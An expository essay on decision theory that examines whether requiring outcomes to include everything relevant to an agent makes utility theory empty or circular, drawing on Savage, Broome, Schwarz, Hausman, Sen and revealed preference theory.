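# Whether a utility function that includes everything relevant becomes empty or circular

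## Preferences, utility functions and the requirement to describe outcomes fully

Decision theory studies how agents, usually people but sometimes firms or committees, choose and how they ought to choose. Its central device is the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy or how they will insure themselves. Philosophers mostly use them to work out what makes a person's preferences consistent. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished these two uses in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). He compared them with two ways of reading logic, as a crude prediction of what people believe or as a test by which people catch their own inconsistencies. Savage wanted to use the theory as a test, "to police my own decisions for consistency".

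Applying the theory requires describing the outcomes, and the standard instruction is to include everything that matters to the agent. Critics think this instruction makes the theory empty or circular. To judge whether it does, one needs to know the rules for preferences and what the utility numbers represent.

### Preference orderings

An option is something the agent can choose, a menu is the set of options available on one occasion, and an outcome is what results from a choice. This section starts with the simplest case, where the agent knows exactly what each option leads to, so the option and its outcome coincide.

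Preferences are comparative. Someone can want both tea and coffee, but she cannot prefer each to the other. Her preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person who prefers tea to both coffee and cocoa, and is indifferent between coffee and cocoa, has complete preferences over the three drinks. Indifference is different from having no answer. Savage's rough test for indifference was to add a tiny bonus to one option, which an indifferent person will then choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a person who may have no answer, because she cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Few people would call her irrational. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman suggests treating completeness as a limit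 on where the theory applies, because people who cannot compare two things cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons.

Transitivity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. She can break this rule even when each of her comparisons looks sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopper comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other balls are equally good. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue ball alone, so her preferences form a circle.

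The usual objection to circular preferences is that they lose money for the person who has them. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays again to swap C for B, and pays a third time to get A back. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of her earlier trades, which she might not do if she remembers them. Savage relied on introspection instead. When he noticed a circle in his own preferences, he felt the discomfort he would feel at a contradiction in his beliefs, and at least one of the three preferences went away when he compared them side by side.

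A ranking that is both complete and transitive is a preference ordering. Other people see an agent's choices rather than her ranking, so there is a companion rule for choices, called contraction consistency or, among economists, property alpha. Under this rule, an agent who chooses an option from a menu also chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it. For example, if she orders fish from a dinner menu, she should still order fish when some of the other dishes are removed.

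Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use a story from Luce and Raiffa to illustrate choices that no single ranking can produce. A man enters a restaurant in a strange city. The waiter offers broiled salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00, and he orders the salmon. The waiter then returns to say that the kitchen also has fried snails and frog's legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak. He therefore chooses salmon from the menu of two dishes and steak from the menu of four. A ranking that produced both choices would have to put salmon above steak and steak above salmon.

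For an agent who picks exactly one item from every menu drawn from a finite set, contraction consistency is equivalent to choosing by a ranking. If she always takes the item she ranks highest, she still takes it when other items are removed, so her choices satisfy contraction consistency. To prove the converse, Osborne and Rubinstein build the ranking from her choices. They list first the item she chooses from the full set, then the item she chooses from what remains, and so on until nothing is left. For any menu, she chose the highest-listed item from a collection that included the whole menu, so by contraction consistency she also chooses it from the menu itself.

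With three items, the condition excludes eighteen of the 24 possible patterns of choice. There is one menu of three items and there are three menus of two, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 patterns. Only six fit a ranking, one for each order of the three items. This count assumes that the agent always chooses its unique favourite, because if ties were allowed, an agent indifferent between all the items would fit every pattern. It also assumes that an item counts as the same item on every menu where it appears.

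### Reading a utility function off a ranking

Hausman has a simple picture of how numbers come in. Jill writes the things she might eat on lined paper, with better things on higher rows and equally good things on the same row. Completeness guarantees that everything has a row, and transitivity that nothing has two. Suppose that bread is on the top row, a banana below it and an apple at the bottom. To get a utility function, Jill numbers the rows in any way she likes, provided that higher rows get higher numbers. Here are two ways:

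| Item | U | U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 3 | 100 |
| Banana | 2 | 7 |
| Apple | 1 | −4 |

Both functions represent her ranking, and neither does it better than the other. By U the step from apple to banana is as large as the step from banana to bread, while by U′ it is far smaller, but this difference corresponds to nothing in Jill. The ranking holds no information about how strongly she feels. All that her utilities record is which row each item stands on, and any change to the numbers that keeps their order leaves the same information in place. (If the alternatives are infinitely many, the result needs a further technical condition of continuity, which every finite list meets automatically.)

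For the same reason, it is a mistake to say that Jill takes the banana over the apple because the banana has more utility. She takes it because she prefers it, and the higher number represents that preference. In the modern theory, "maximising utility" means only that the agent never chooses an option she ranks below another she could have had. The phrase still sounds like the pursuit of some substance, and nineteenth-century writers did often use "utility" to mean pleasure. The modern theory puts no limit on what an agent may rank highly. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a person who always chooses whatever hurts most is rational in this sense.

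### Gambles and the sure-thing principle

Most choices have uncertain results, and a ranking of the possible outcomes is often not enough to decide between them. Suppose Jill prefers bread to a banana and a banana to an apple. She can have the banana for certain, or toss a fair coin and get bread on heads and an apple on tails. Her ranking does not settle which she should choose. The standard theory compares the options by expected utility, the average of their outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. If her utilities are 10 for bread, 6 for the banana and 0 for the apple, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and she should take the banana. If the banana's utility is only 4, she should toss, even though she ranks the three foods in the same order.

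The gaps between the numbers now reflect Jill's preferences among gambles. If she is indifferent between the certain banana and the toss, then the banana is at 5 on a scale with bread at 10 and the apple at 0. Thoma's *Decision Theory* sets out the theorems behind this procedure. If an agent's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, there is a utility function for which she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Under the axioms used by Savage and by von Neumann and Morgenstern, this function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

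Under the sure-thing principle, a preference between two gambles does not depend on the states in which both give the same outcome. Jill's coin can illustrate this axiom, which will cause the most problems later.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bread | apple |
| 2 | banana | apple |
| 3 | bread | banana |
| 4 | banana | banana |

Gambles 1 and 2 both give an apple on tails, so only what they give on heads can be a reason to prefer one to the other. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same as gambles 1 and 2 respectively, except that both give a banana on tails. So if Jill prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2, she must prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4. An agent who maximises expected utility always meets this requirement, because tails adds the same amount to the expected utility of both gambles in a pair. The difference in expected utility is therefore ½ × (utility of bread − utility of banana) for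 each pair.

Savage introduced the idea with a businessman who is deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy now. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily, except perhaps the simple ordering of options. But the subtraction in Jill's case works only if the apple she gets on tails is the same outcome in gambles 1 and 2, as it is in the table. If she cares what she would have won on heads, the two apples may be different outcomes.

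### "Everything that matters to the agent"

The man in the restaurant raises the same difficulty. Osborne and Rubinstein reasonably suggest that a kitchen that prepares snails and frog's legs probably knows how to cook a steak, so the news about the menu led him to expect a better one. His choices were inconsistent only because the word "steak" covered two outcomes. If "good steak" and "poor steak" are listed separately, one ranking covers everything he did: good steak, salmon, poor steak, snails, frog's legs.

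*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1970 statement that a description of the objects of choice must include "everything that matters to the agent". Hausman explains why with the example of coffee and beer. He can't say which he prefers, because it depends on the hour, the food and the weather. A person may want coffee with cereal at seven in the morning, but beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. If the outcomes are just "coffee" and "beer", this person prefers each to the other, and no assignment of numbers can represent that. If the descriptions include the circumstances, there are four outcomes instead of two, and the same tastes can fit the axioms because the person can rank the outcomes consistently, for example beer after mowing, coffee at breakfast, coffee after mowing, then beer at breakfast.

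Savage also defined outcomes broadly. He called them "consequences" and said a consequence is "anything that may happen to the person". His examples include money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. He also saw that describing an outcome only by what someone owns often leaves out too much. A man going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both, and which he prefers depends on whether there will be water. For Savage, buying either one is an act, and its consequences are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with no shade, fiddling with a new racket while everyone else swims. Learning where the picnic is should not change the man's preferences among consequences like these.

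Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce for whether an outcome is described in enough detail. The description is not detailed enough if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. Few everyday descriptions pass this test. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, applies the same thought to a choice between one scoop of ice cream and two. Jack's preference depends on whether he has had a large dinner, has an upset stomach or is on a diet, and on whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his elegant suit. Hausman concludes that, strictly, preferences rank complete states of the world, which may differ only in the number of scoops. He regards this as an idealisation, and in ordinary cases he still talks about, for example, a preference for beer.

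### Utility over goods and utility over everything

Much of economics uses a narrower notion, in which consumers rank bundles containing different quantities of goods, with money often standing in for everything else. The weakness of this approach is that people usually want goods for what they can do with them. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Economists have tried to fix this by adding a separate account of what households produce from the goods they buy, but such accounts are hard to specify precisely.

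Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give an example in which the two notions lead to different conclusions. Emily is buying a mug, cannot decide between a red one and a blue one, and more or less arbitrarily takes the red. Later someone offers her £1 to swap it for the blue mug, and she refuses, as many people would. If utility attaches only to goods, her choices are inconsistent. If the red mug were worth more to her, she would not have been undecided in the shop, and if the two were worth the same, she should take the blue mug and the pound. But if utility covers everything she cares about, she may dislike giving up what she already owns. "Keeping the red mug" and "getting the red mug" are then different outcomes, and her choices are consistent.

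Schwarz prefers the wider notion because real people do care about such things, and a model that leaves them out misstates their values. But the narrow one makes inconsistency easier to detect. Two choices are enough to show that Emily is inconsistent if the outcomes are just mugs, but not if they also include everything about the mugs that she might care about, and it is unclear how many choices would then be enough. *Objects of revealed preference* (2019) illustrates the problem with someone who chooses an apple over a banana. The person may have wanted to leave the banana for a friend, or may like taking whatever is on the left, or may have a taste for apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. Once the descriptions are fine enough to allow for all this, the same option never turns up in two different choices, so an observer can no longer work out utilities by comparing choices, a problem for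 which Schwarz knows of no good solution.

This leads to three objections to the full-description requirement. The first is that it makes utility theory empty, because if any difference can separate two outcomes, some utility function will fit whatever anyone does. The second is that it makes explanations circular, because a preference that already includes every consideration the agent judges relevant, as it does on Hausman's account, explains her choice only by repeating it. The third is that a model with nothing relevant left out would be as large as the world it models, which is why Savage confined actual decisions to what he called small worlds.

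Defenders reply that people plainly care about things that a list of goods leaves out. One is the process of choosing, so that how a person got something is part of what she got. Another is fairness, which can make a prize won in a fair draw a different outcome from the same prize given as a favour. Some defenders also include commitments in the ranking, so that a promise or a moral rule helps determine which option ranks highest.

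## The charge of emptiness

The philosopher John Broome gave this charge its best-known form in *Weighing Goods* (1991), with the example of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and he considers that choice cultured, not cowardly. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down mountaineering for home. These three preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

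Maurice doesn't seem irrational, though. He has a sensible reason for each preference, and the reasons don't conflict. The usual response is that "staying at home" covers two outcomes, one in which he is a coward and one in which he isn't. Listing them separately removes the circle, because his ranking from best to worst is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that cases like this are easy to make up. They need only a consideration that comes up in some of the agent's comparisons but not in others. In Filipović's example, an investor called Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only objective is a higher return. Herb thinks Fiat is a good investment when the alternative is Renault, but hates the idea of it when the alternative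 is Volkswagen. He also hates the idea of Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat.

Herb has nothing like cowardice to appeal to, and his preferences seem circular, but the same repair works for him. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his preferences are transitive, with the first option at the top, followed by Renault, Volkswagen and then the second option. The repair would work for anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whatever A, B and C are.

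Broome used this to attack a view known as moderate Humeanism. David Hume wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. Moderate Humeans agree that no preference is irrational taken by itself, but they think that a set of preferences is irrational if its members are inconsistent with one another. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument in seven steps, roughly as follows:

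1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences are rational, yet they appear to be intransitive.
3. They turn out to be transitive once "home" is split in two.
4. But if people may split outcomes however they like, every set of preferences can be made transitive, and transitivity rules nothing out.
5. There are two ways to prevent this: forbid some of the splits, or require people to be indifferent between some of the outcomes that result.
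6. A moderate Humean can accept neither, because each amounts to saying that some preferences are irrational in themselves.
7. So moderate Humeanism collapses into extreme Humeanism, on which any preferences at all are rational.

The conclusion is so damaging because, as Filipović explains, moderate Humeans require only consistency. If they gave up transitivity, they would have no grounds for criticizing Herb, while someone who also thought that certain desires were foolish could still criticize him.

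### Every pattern of choice maximises some utility function

Step 4 is the crucial one, and Herb is only one example of it. The general result has a very short proof.

Suppose an agent picks one item from every menu that can be made from any finite collection of items. Her picks can follow any pattern, or none. We can tag each item with the menu it is on, so that "tea from the menu of tea and coffee" and "tea from the menu of tea, coffee and cocoa" are different options. We can then give each tagged option a utility of 1 if she chooses it from its menu and 0 if she doesn't. Every menu now has exactly one option with a utility of 1, and she always picks that option, so she maximises utility whatever her choices are.

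Here is how it works for someone with very odd taste in drinks:

| Menu | Chosen (utility 1) | Not chosen (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee, cocoa | coffee | tea, cocoa |
| tea, coffee | tea | coffee |
| coffee, cocoa | cocoa | coffee |
| tea, cocoa | tea | cocoa |

She picks coffee when all three drinks are available, but never when there are only two. If the options are just the three drinks, her choices follow one of the 18 patterns, out of 24, that no ranking can produce. With the tags there are nine options, and a ranking that puts the four she picks above the other five produces all her choices. The same method works for the other 17 patterns.

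In the tagging proof, each chosen option comes out strictly better than the alternatives. This is a stronger result than the fact that an agent indifferent between everything would fit every pattern of choice. If the tags include the day, the proof also covers someone who chooses tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday from the same menu. The chooser doesn't have to be a person, so the proof applies to a roulette wheel as well.

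Uncertainty makes no difference either. We can tag every outcome with its gamble as well as its menu, and give a utility of 1 to all the outcomes of the chosen gamble and 0 to all the others. The chosen gamble then has an expected utility of 1 and its rivals have 0, whatever the probabilities. Suppose that Jill, from the earlier example, prefers gamble 1 (bread on heads, an apple on tails) to gamble 2 (a banana on heads, an apple on tails), but prefers a banana for certain to gamble 3 (bread on heads, a banana on tails). These preferences violate the sure-thing principle if outcomes are described only by the food she gets. With the tags, gambles 1 and 2 no longer give the same outcome on tails, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

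Contraction consistency, the rule about smaller menus, also becomes vacuous. If someone takes cocoa off the menu, the tags on tea and coffee change, so the smaller menu contains two options that were not on the larger one. No two menus ever share an option, so the agent can never break the rule. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find that the rule is vacuous too under the more natural redescriptions that philosophers have proposed for well-known counterexamples to it.

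Transitivity differs slightly because it still has implications for Maurice after the split. He prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he must prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. But he can never face this choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is available. Broome's conclusion is therefore about what he called practical preferences, those between options a person could actually have to choose between. Transitivity no longer constrains these, even if it constrains what Maurice would say about a choice he can only imagine.

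### Three complaints

Some decision theorists saw the problem well before Broome, and Baccelli and Mongin quote several of them. In 1968 Howard Raiffa considered treating winning nothing and regretting one's choice as a different outcome from winning nothing without regret. This would reconcile expected utility theory with some awkward preferences among gambles, but Raiffa complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that, without constraints, "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms", which leaves the theory empty as a description of what people do and as a standard for what they should do. In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson made a similar point about another of Savage's axioms, under which the event a person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. They said the axiom would become a tautology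 if theorists redefined the consequences every time someone seemed to violate it, so theorists would have to accept some violations as real.

The charge of emptiness combines three complaints: that no evidence could refute the theory, that it can't be used to criticise anyone, and that its axioms hold only vacuously. They are easy to confuse, but a redescription can be open to one and not another.

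The complaint about evidence is clearly right about the tagged utility function. If the person in the table had chosen differently, the ones and zeros would be in different places and the theory would fit just as well. The function is also useless for prediction. If we add hot milk to the drinks, every menu with milk on it consists of new options, and nobody can fill in their utilities until she has chosen.

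Whether the theory can still be used for criticism depends on who describes the outcomes. Savage wanted to check his own decisions for consistency, and someone doing that usually has some idea of what she cares about. Adding a tag to an outcome could remove an inconsistency, but that doesn't help her if the tag means nothing to her. The philosopher James Dreier argued in 1996 that an unusual preference might make sense of what someone does, but if she doesn't have that preference, her inconsistency is real.

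This applies to Herb too. Filipović stipulates that Herb wants only a higher return, but a Fiat share pays the same whichever other share he could have bought. If Herb knows this and cares only about the return, then the two Fiat outcomes are the same by his own standards, and he has made a mistake that someone could point out to him. If he hates owning Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, then the return isn't the only thing he wants, and his preferences, though strange, are no longer obviously inconsistent.

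Filipović would object that people with circular preferences can usually give some reason for each of them, so if the agent decides which reasons are relevant, there will be few circles left to criticise. That seems correct, and it is a serious limitation, though a smaller one than the proof suggests. The theory can still be used against a person unless she sincerely stands by a description on which her preferences are consistent, and people do sometimes find on reflection that they had no reason for a preference, as Savage said had happened to him.

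Baccelli and Mongin call this vacuity logical triviality, and they think it is a defect even when the redescription is true to what the agent cares about. They would like the axiom, together with some of the agent's preferences, to imply the puzzling ones, so that the counterexample becomes a confirmation. If the axiom holds only because it doesn't apply to the case, it explains nothing. They compare this requirement to scientific explanation, in which the fact to be explained has to follow from the law.

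This is a demanding standard. The man in the restaurant switched from salmon to steak because the longer menu led him to expect a good steak. On this explanation, contraction consistency holds vacuously, since the steak he turned down is not the steak he later ordered. But the explanation isn't empty, because it can be tested. If a friend had told him beforehand that the kitchen was excellent, he should have ordered steak from the menu of two dishes, and choosing the salmon anyway would have counted against the explanation. This test is possible because a good steak can appear on many menus, whereas "steak from the menu of four dishes" can appear on only one. So the vacuity of an axiom is a bad sign mainly when the new descriptions are so specific that they never apply twice.

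### Accepting the result

In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz accepts everything in the proof but denies that it is an objection. For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. Behaving that way is a good means to her goal, so a general theory of how goals and beliefs lead to action ought to allow it.

Schwarz thinks economists and philosophers disagree about this largely because they mean different things by "utility". Economists use the narrow notion, utility over goods, to derive regularities in consumer behaviour such as the law of demand. Philosophers want to know how someone should act to promote her goals in light of her information, whatever the goals are. Descriptions in terms of goods have no special status for that purpose, and Schwarz objects to the assumption that anyone who uses a different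 description is "redescribing" something.

He also rejects limits on redescription, because he thinks they put the fault in the wrong place. His lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, give the example of someone whose abusive partner manipulates her into harmful or degrading acts. She wants to please her partner so strongly that these acts may be an effective way of getting what she wants. We can say that she shouldn't want this so much, but it would be a mistake to say that she is bad at pursuing her goals, as we would have to if utility meant her welfare.

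So Schwarz can criticise people for their desires. But if utility theory permits all behaviour and the criticism comes from elsewhere, it is less clear what purpose the theory serves. His notes distinguish three questions: how to act given your goals and beliefs, what to believe, and what to want. Utility theory is an answer to the first question, which people can get wrong.

In 1980, the economist John Harsanyi, a leading decision theorist who later won a Nobel prize, imagined a measure that passes only if all 1,000 eligible voters vote for it. Voting is slightly inconvenient, but it would be better for everyone to vote and the measure to pass than for nobody to vote. Harsanyi claimed that rational voters who care only about the common good will vote only if they are reasonably sure that the other 999 will. But suppose each vote reduces society's welfare by one unit. Then the measure must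 be worth more than 1,000 units for it to be better that everyone votes. If a voter thinks there is a chance of just 0.001 that all the others will vote, the expected benefit of her vote is more than 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit, which outweighs the inconvenience. So, contrary to Harsanyi's claim, she should vote even though she is almost certain that the measure will fail.

Redescribing the voter's goals does not solve Harsanyi's problem. If she hates voting for lost causes, she might be right to stay at home, but then she is no longer one of the voters Harsanyi was discussing, who care only about the common good. The theory has plenty of content once the goals and beliefs are given, but it has none about behaviour alone.

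The notes give a similar answer to the complaint about evidence. Many respectable scientific theories can be tested only together with background assumptions. We can safely assume that players in the world chess championship want to win and know where the pieces are. If one of them kept giving away pieces for nothing, it would be hard to keep these assumptions and still claim that he was maximising expected utility. Someone could insist that he secretly wanted to lose, but that could be checked against other evidence, such as how he had prepared and whether anyone had paid him.

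Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, is also compatible with any motion if we may postulate whatever forces we like. It becomes informative when combined with independent claims about the forces, such as the law of gravity. Utility theory needs independent claims about what people want, and these are much less precise than the law of gravity. We have such claims for chess players, but for someone choosing a holiday we may have to rely on what he tells us.

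Schwarz admits that his view has drawbacks. The most serious is that it breaks John von Neumann's standard method of measuring utility, which compares outcomes with gambles, as Jill did with the banana and the coin toss. Suppose Jill dislikes getting her food by chance, so that one of the outcomes is "bread, with no gamble involved". We would then have to ask her about a coin toss that gives her bread with no gamble involved, which is impossible. If people may care about anything, we can't assume that every gamble between outcomes is possible. Either completeness or most of the other axioms then become implausible, and so does one of the main arguments for maximising expected utility, which relies on them.

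The money-pump argument is weaker too. The stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays thirty cents to trade round the circle and get A back. If she cares about what the alternative was, she can say that she began with the worst outcome on her list, having A when the alternative was C, and ended with the best, having A when the alternative was B, so she got something for her money. The dealer can offer her C again and start over, but by her own account she hasn't paid to end up where she began, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

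Utility can be measured without gambles. In the 1960s Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in which people rank propositions, including vague ones. "I get bread with no gamble involved, or I get an apple" is a consistent proposition, and how much Jill would like it to be true depends on how likely she thinks each half is. If her preferences among such propositions satisfy certain axioms, they can be represented by utilities and degrees of belief. This avoids the problem with impossible gambles, but Schwarz notes that these preferences are even further removed from what people are disposed to choose than the ones von Neumann used.

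That matters because philosophers have also wanted to use the theory to explain what beliefs and desires are. On one view, to have certain beliefs and desires is, very roughly, to act in a way that would make sense given them. But a chess player's moves make sense whether he wants to win or only wants to make those very moves. Nearly everyone would say that he wants to win, but the tagging proof implies that the moves alone can't be the reason for saying so.

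## The charge of circularity

Anyone who explains a chess player's moves by his wish to win must know something about him besides the moves. Otherwise the explanation is circular: he gave away his queen because he preferred to, and the only evidence that he preferred to is that he gave it away.

Circularity differs from emptiness. A theory is empty if it fits whatever anyone does, and circular if it explains a thing by that same thing. Suppose a chess player tells his wife on Monday that a gambler has paid him to lose, and on Tuesday he gives away his queen. Utility theory is empty here because, given a different goal, it would have fitted a brilliant win just as well. But it isn't circular, because his actual goal explains the blunder and his wife knew about that goal beforehand. A theory can also be circular without being empty. Contraction consistency rules out most patterns of choice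 among three drinks if the options are just the drinks, so an economist who adopts it has a theory that evidence could refute. But if "she prefers tea" only means that she chooses tea, he can't explain why she chose tea by saying that she preferred it.

How serious the circularity is depends on how preference relates to choice. If a choice is merely our only evidence for a preference, the preference may still explain the choice well, just as a burglar's standing in a flower bed explains a footprint even when the footprint is the only evidence that he stood there. Such an explanation is hard to check, but it isn't circular. The problem is much more serious if preferring something just is choosing it. Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that, on this view, a diner who explains his vegetarian meal by his preference for it is saying that he chose it because he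 chose it.

### Reading preferences off choices

Some economists do define preference in this way. Their view, revealed preference theory, goes back to 1938, when Paul Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics. Most economists at the time thought that nobody could measure it. He replaced it with a condition on what people buy. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when she could have bought another, she buys the second only when she cannot buy the first. Later economists worked out how to construct a utility function from a finite record of such choices. Beck does not object to these tools, which are useful for finding out what people prefer. The serious circularity comes only from the further claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice.

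The economist Ken Binmore accepts this claim and its consequences. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, quotes his remarks about an agent called Pandora, who chooses b over a. Binmore denies, as Hausman would, that she does so because b has more utility. But he also denies that she chooses b because she prefers it. In his view, we say that she prefers b because she chooses it. This avoids the circle, but her preferences then no longer help explain why she chose b. Binmore can still use Pandora's past choices to predict her future ones, which he thinks is the purpose of the theory.

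Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected to a stronger use of the same definition, which is to claim that everyone is self-interested. The economist Francis Edgeworth had written in 1881 that self-interest alone moves every agent, although he didn't think real people were like that. Sen described how a theorist can make the claim true of everyone by definition. If you choose x and reject y, the theorist says you have revealed a preference for x, and he defines your personal utility as a number that is higher for whatever you prefer. Unless your choices are inconsistent, you then maximise your own utility, whether you are "a raving altruist" or care only about yourself. Sen called this definitional egoism, and noted that Joseph Butler had preached against the idea 250 years earlier.

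If a nurse gives a third of her pay to famine relief, "she maximises her utility" might mean only that she ranked giving the money above keeping it. It might also mean that she gave it for her own benefit, which is a claim about her motives and may well be false. The definitions support only the first reading. Sen held that a choice can be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's welfare is only one, and that commitments can even lead people to choose against their preferences.

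Dropping the talk of self-interest doesn't remove the circularity, because economists would still be explaining behaviour by preferences that they had defined by behaviour. Sen nevertheless agreed with Samuelson that the theory isn't meaningless, because it requires choices to be consistent and people's actual choices might not be. He thought consistency was difficult to test, since someone who has tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday may simply like variety, and tastes change over longer periods. He expected a poll of economists to find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it plainly false.

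He also rejected the idea that choices are our only guide to what people prefer. He joked that the idea wasn't confined to economists, since an English literature exam in Calcutta had once asked him to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say which he would choose.

### A score that needs the decision first

The circularity also has a computational version. A second program can be wrapped around any program that receives inputs and produces actions. The wrapper runs the original program, gives a score of 1 to the action it produces and 0 to every other action, and then carries out the action with the highest score. The combined program maximises a utility function whatever the original program does, even if it picks its actions at random.

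But the wrapper can't assign any scores until it has the decision, so deleting the scoring step wouldn't change the program's behavior. The wrapper does select the action with the highest number, so in a sense the function is its own, but that number can't explain the decision because it was derived from it.

In a simple chess program, by contrast, the scores do explain the moves. The program counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook and three for a bishop, looks a few moves ahead, and plays whatever leads to the best total. It can score a position before selecting a move, and if the programmer lowers the queen to two points, the program will start swapping its queen for a bishop.

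The objection therefore applies to the function from the tagging proof, but not to every function that someone has worked out from choices. A friend who has noted how Jill ranks bread, bananas and apples can order for her from a menu she hasn't seen. Jill could also use the list herself if she were too tired to think, even if she never does, because the ranking exists before the decision.

### Preferences as causes of choice

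Hausman rejects the definition of preference as choice, which produces the circularity. In his view, preferences are total comparative evaluations, or mental rankings that take into account everything the agent considers relevant. They cause choices only in combination with beliefs, so a preference can't be the same thing as a choice.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would be wrong about Tony and would be surprised to see him at Vesuvio the following week.

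People also have preferences about things they can't choose. A voter wants one candidate to win, and this explains her vote, but she doesn't choose the result. Similarly, the first player in a game may have to rank outcomes that only the second player can choose between.

If preferences are mental states, there can be evidence for them apart from the choices they explain. Beck takes another case from Guala, in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and he is sorry there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is a reason to think he would contribute if his neighbours did, and a friend could notice it before anyone had given any money. Even without such evidence, a preference could be real and explain something. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare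 preferences to electrons, which scientists can't observe directly either.

So Hausman avoids a circular definition, but the word "total" brings back some of the problem. If someone's preferences include everything that moves her apart from her beliefs and constraints, she can never choose against them. Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, notes that this brings Hausman fairly close to revealed preference theory, because an observer who knows her beliefs and constraints can reliably infer her preferences from what she does. Beck adds that it becomes almost true by definition that people choose what they prefer, which makes the preference a very shallow explanation of any single choice. It is like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. The power is distinct from the sleep and may really cause it, but citing it explains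 very little.

Hausman concedes that explanations would be trivial if economists could say only that people choose what they most prefer among the options they believe they have. To avoid this, economists must also say something about how people form preferences between actions. In the standard theory, those preferences depend on preferences among the actions' consequences and on beliefs about how likely the consequences are.

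Suppose David books a refundable hotel room for £120 when he could have had the same room without refunds for £100. Saying that he preferred it isn't informative. But suppose we know that he wants to spend as little as possible on average, and thinks there is one chance in four that he will have to cancel. The refundable room then costs him ¾ × £120 = £90 on average, which is less than £100. This explains his choice and also implies that he would choose differently if he were more confident about the trip. If he thought the chance of cancelling were one in ten, the refundable room would cost £108 on average, so he should book the non-refundable one.

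Consumer theory usually doesn't cover what people do with the goods they buy, but it still avoids triviality because it explains purchases by prices and incomes as well as preferences. Hausman wants economists to study how preferences form much more than they do, and complains that they usually leave such questions to others.

### Do preferences have to be mental?

In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) argues that economists do not and should not use Hausman's concept of preference as a "total" ranking, and that they don't need an explicit definition of preference. He took Hausman to be saying that people form their preferences by weighing every relevant consideration, which is psychologically implausible. Hausman replies that "total" refers only to what the ranking covers, and that the ranking may rest on a whim. If Angner is right that economists need no definition, they can avoid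 the circularity that comes from defining preferences by choices. But "he preferred it" would still be a trivial explanation of a choice unless they could say something about why he preferred it.

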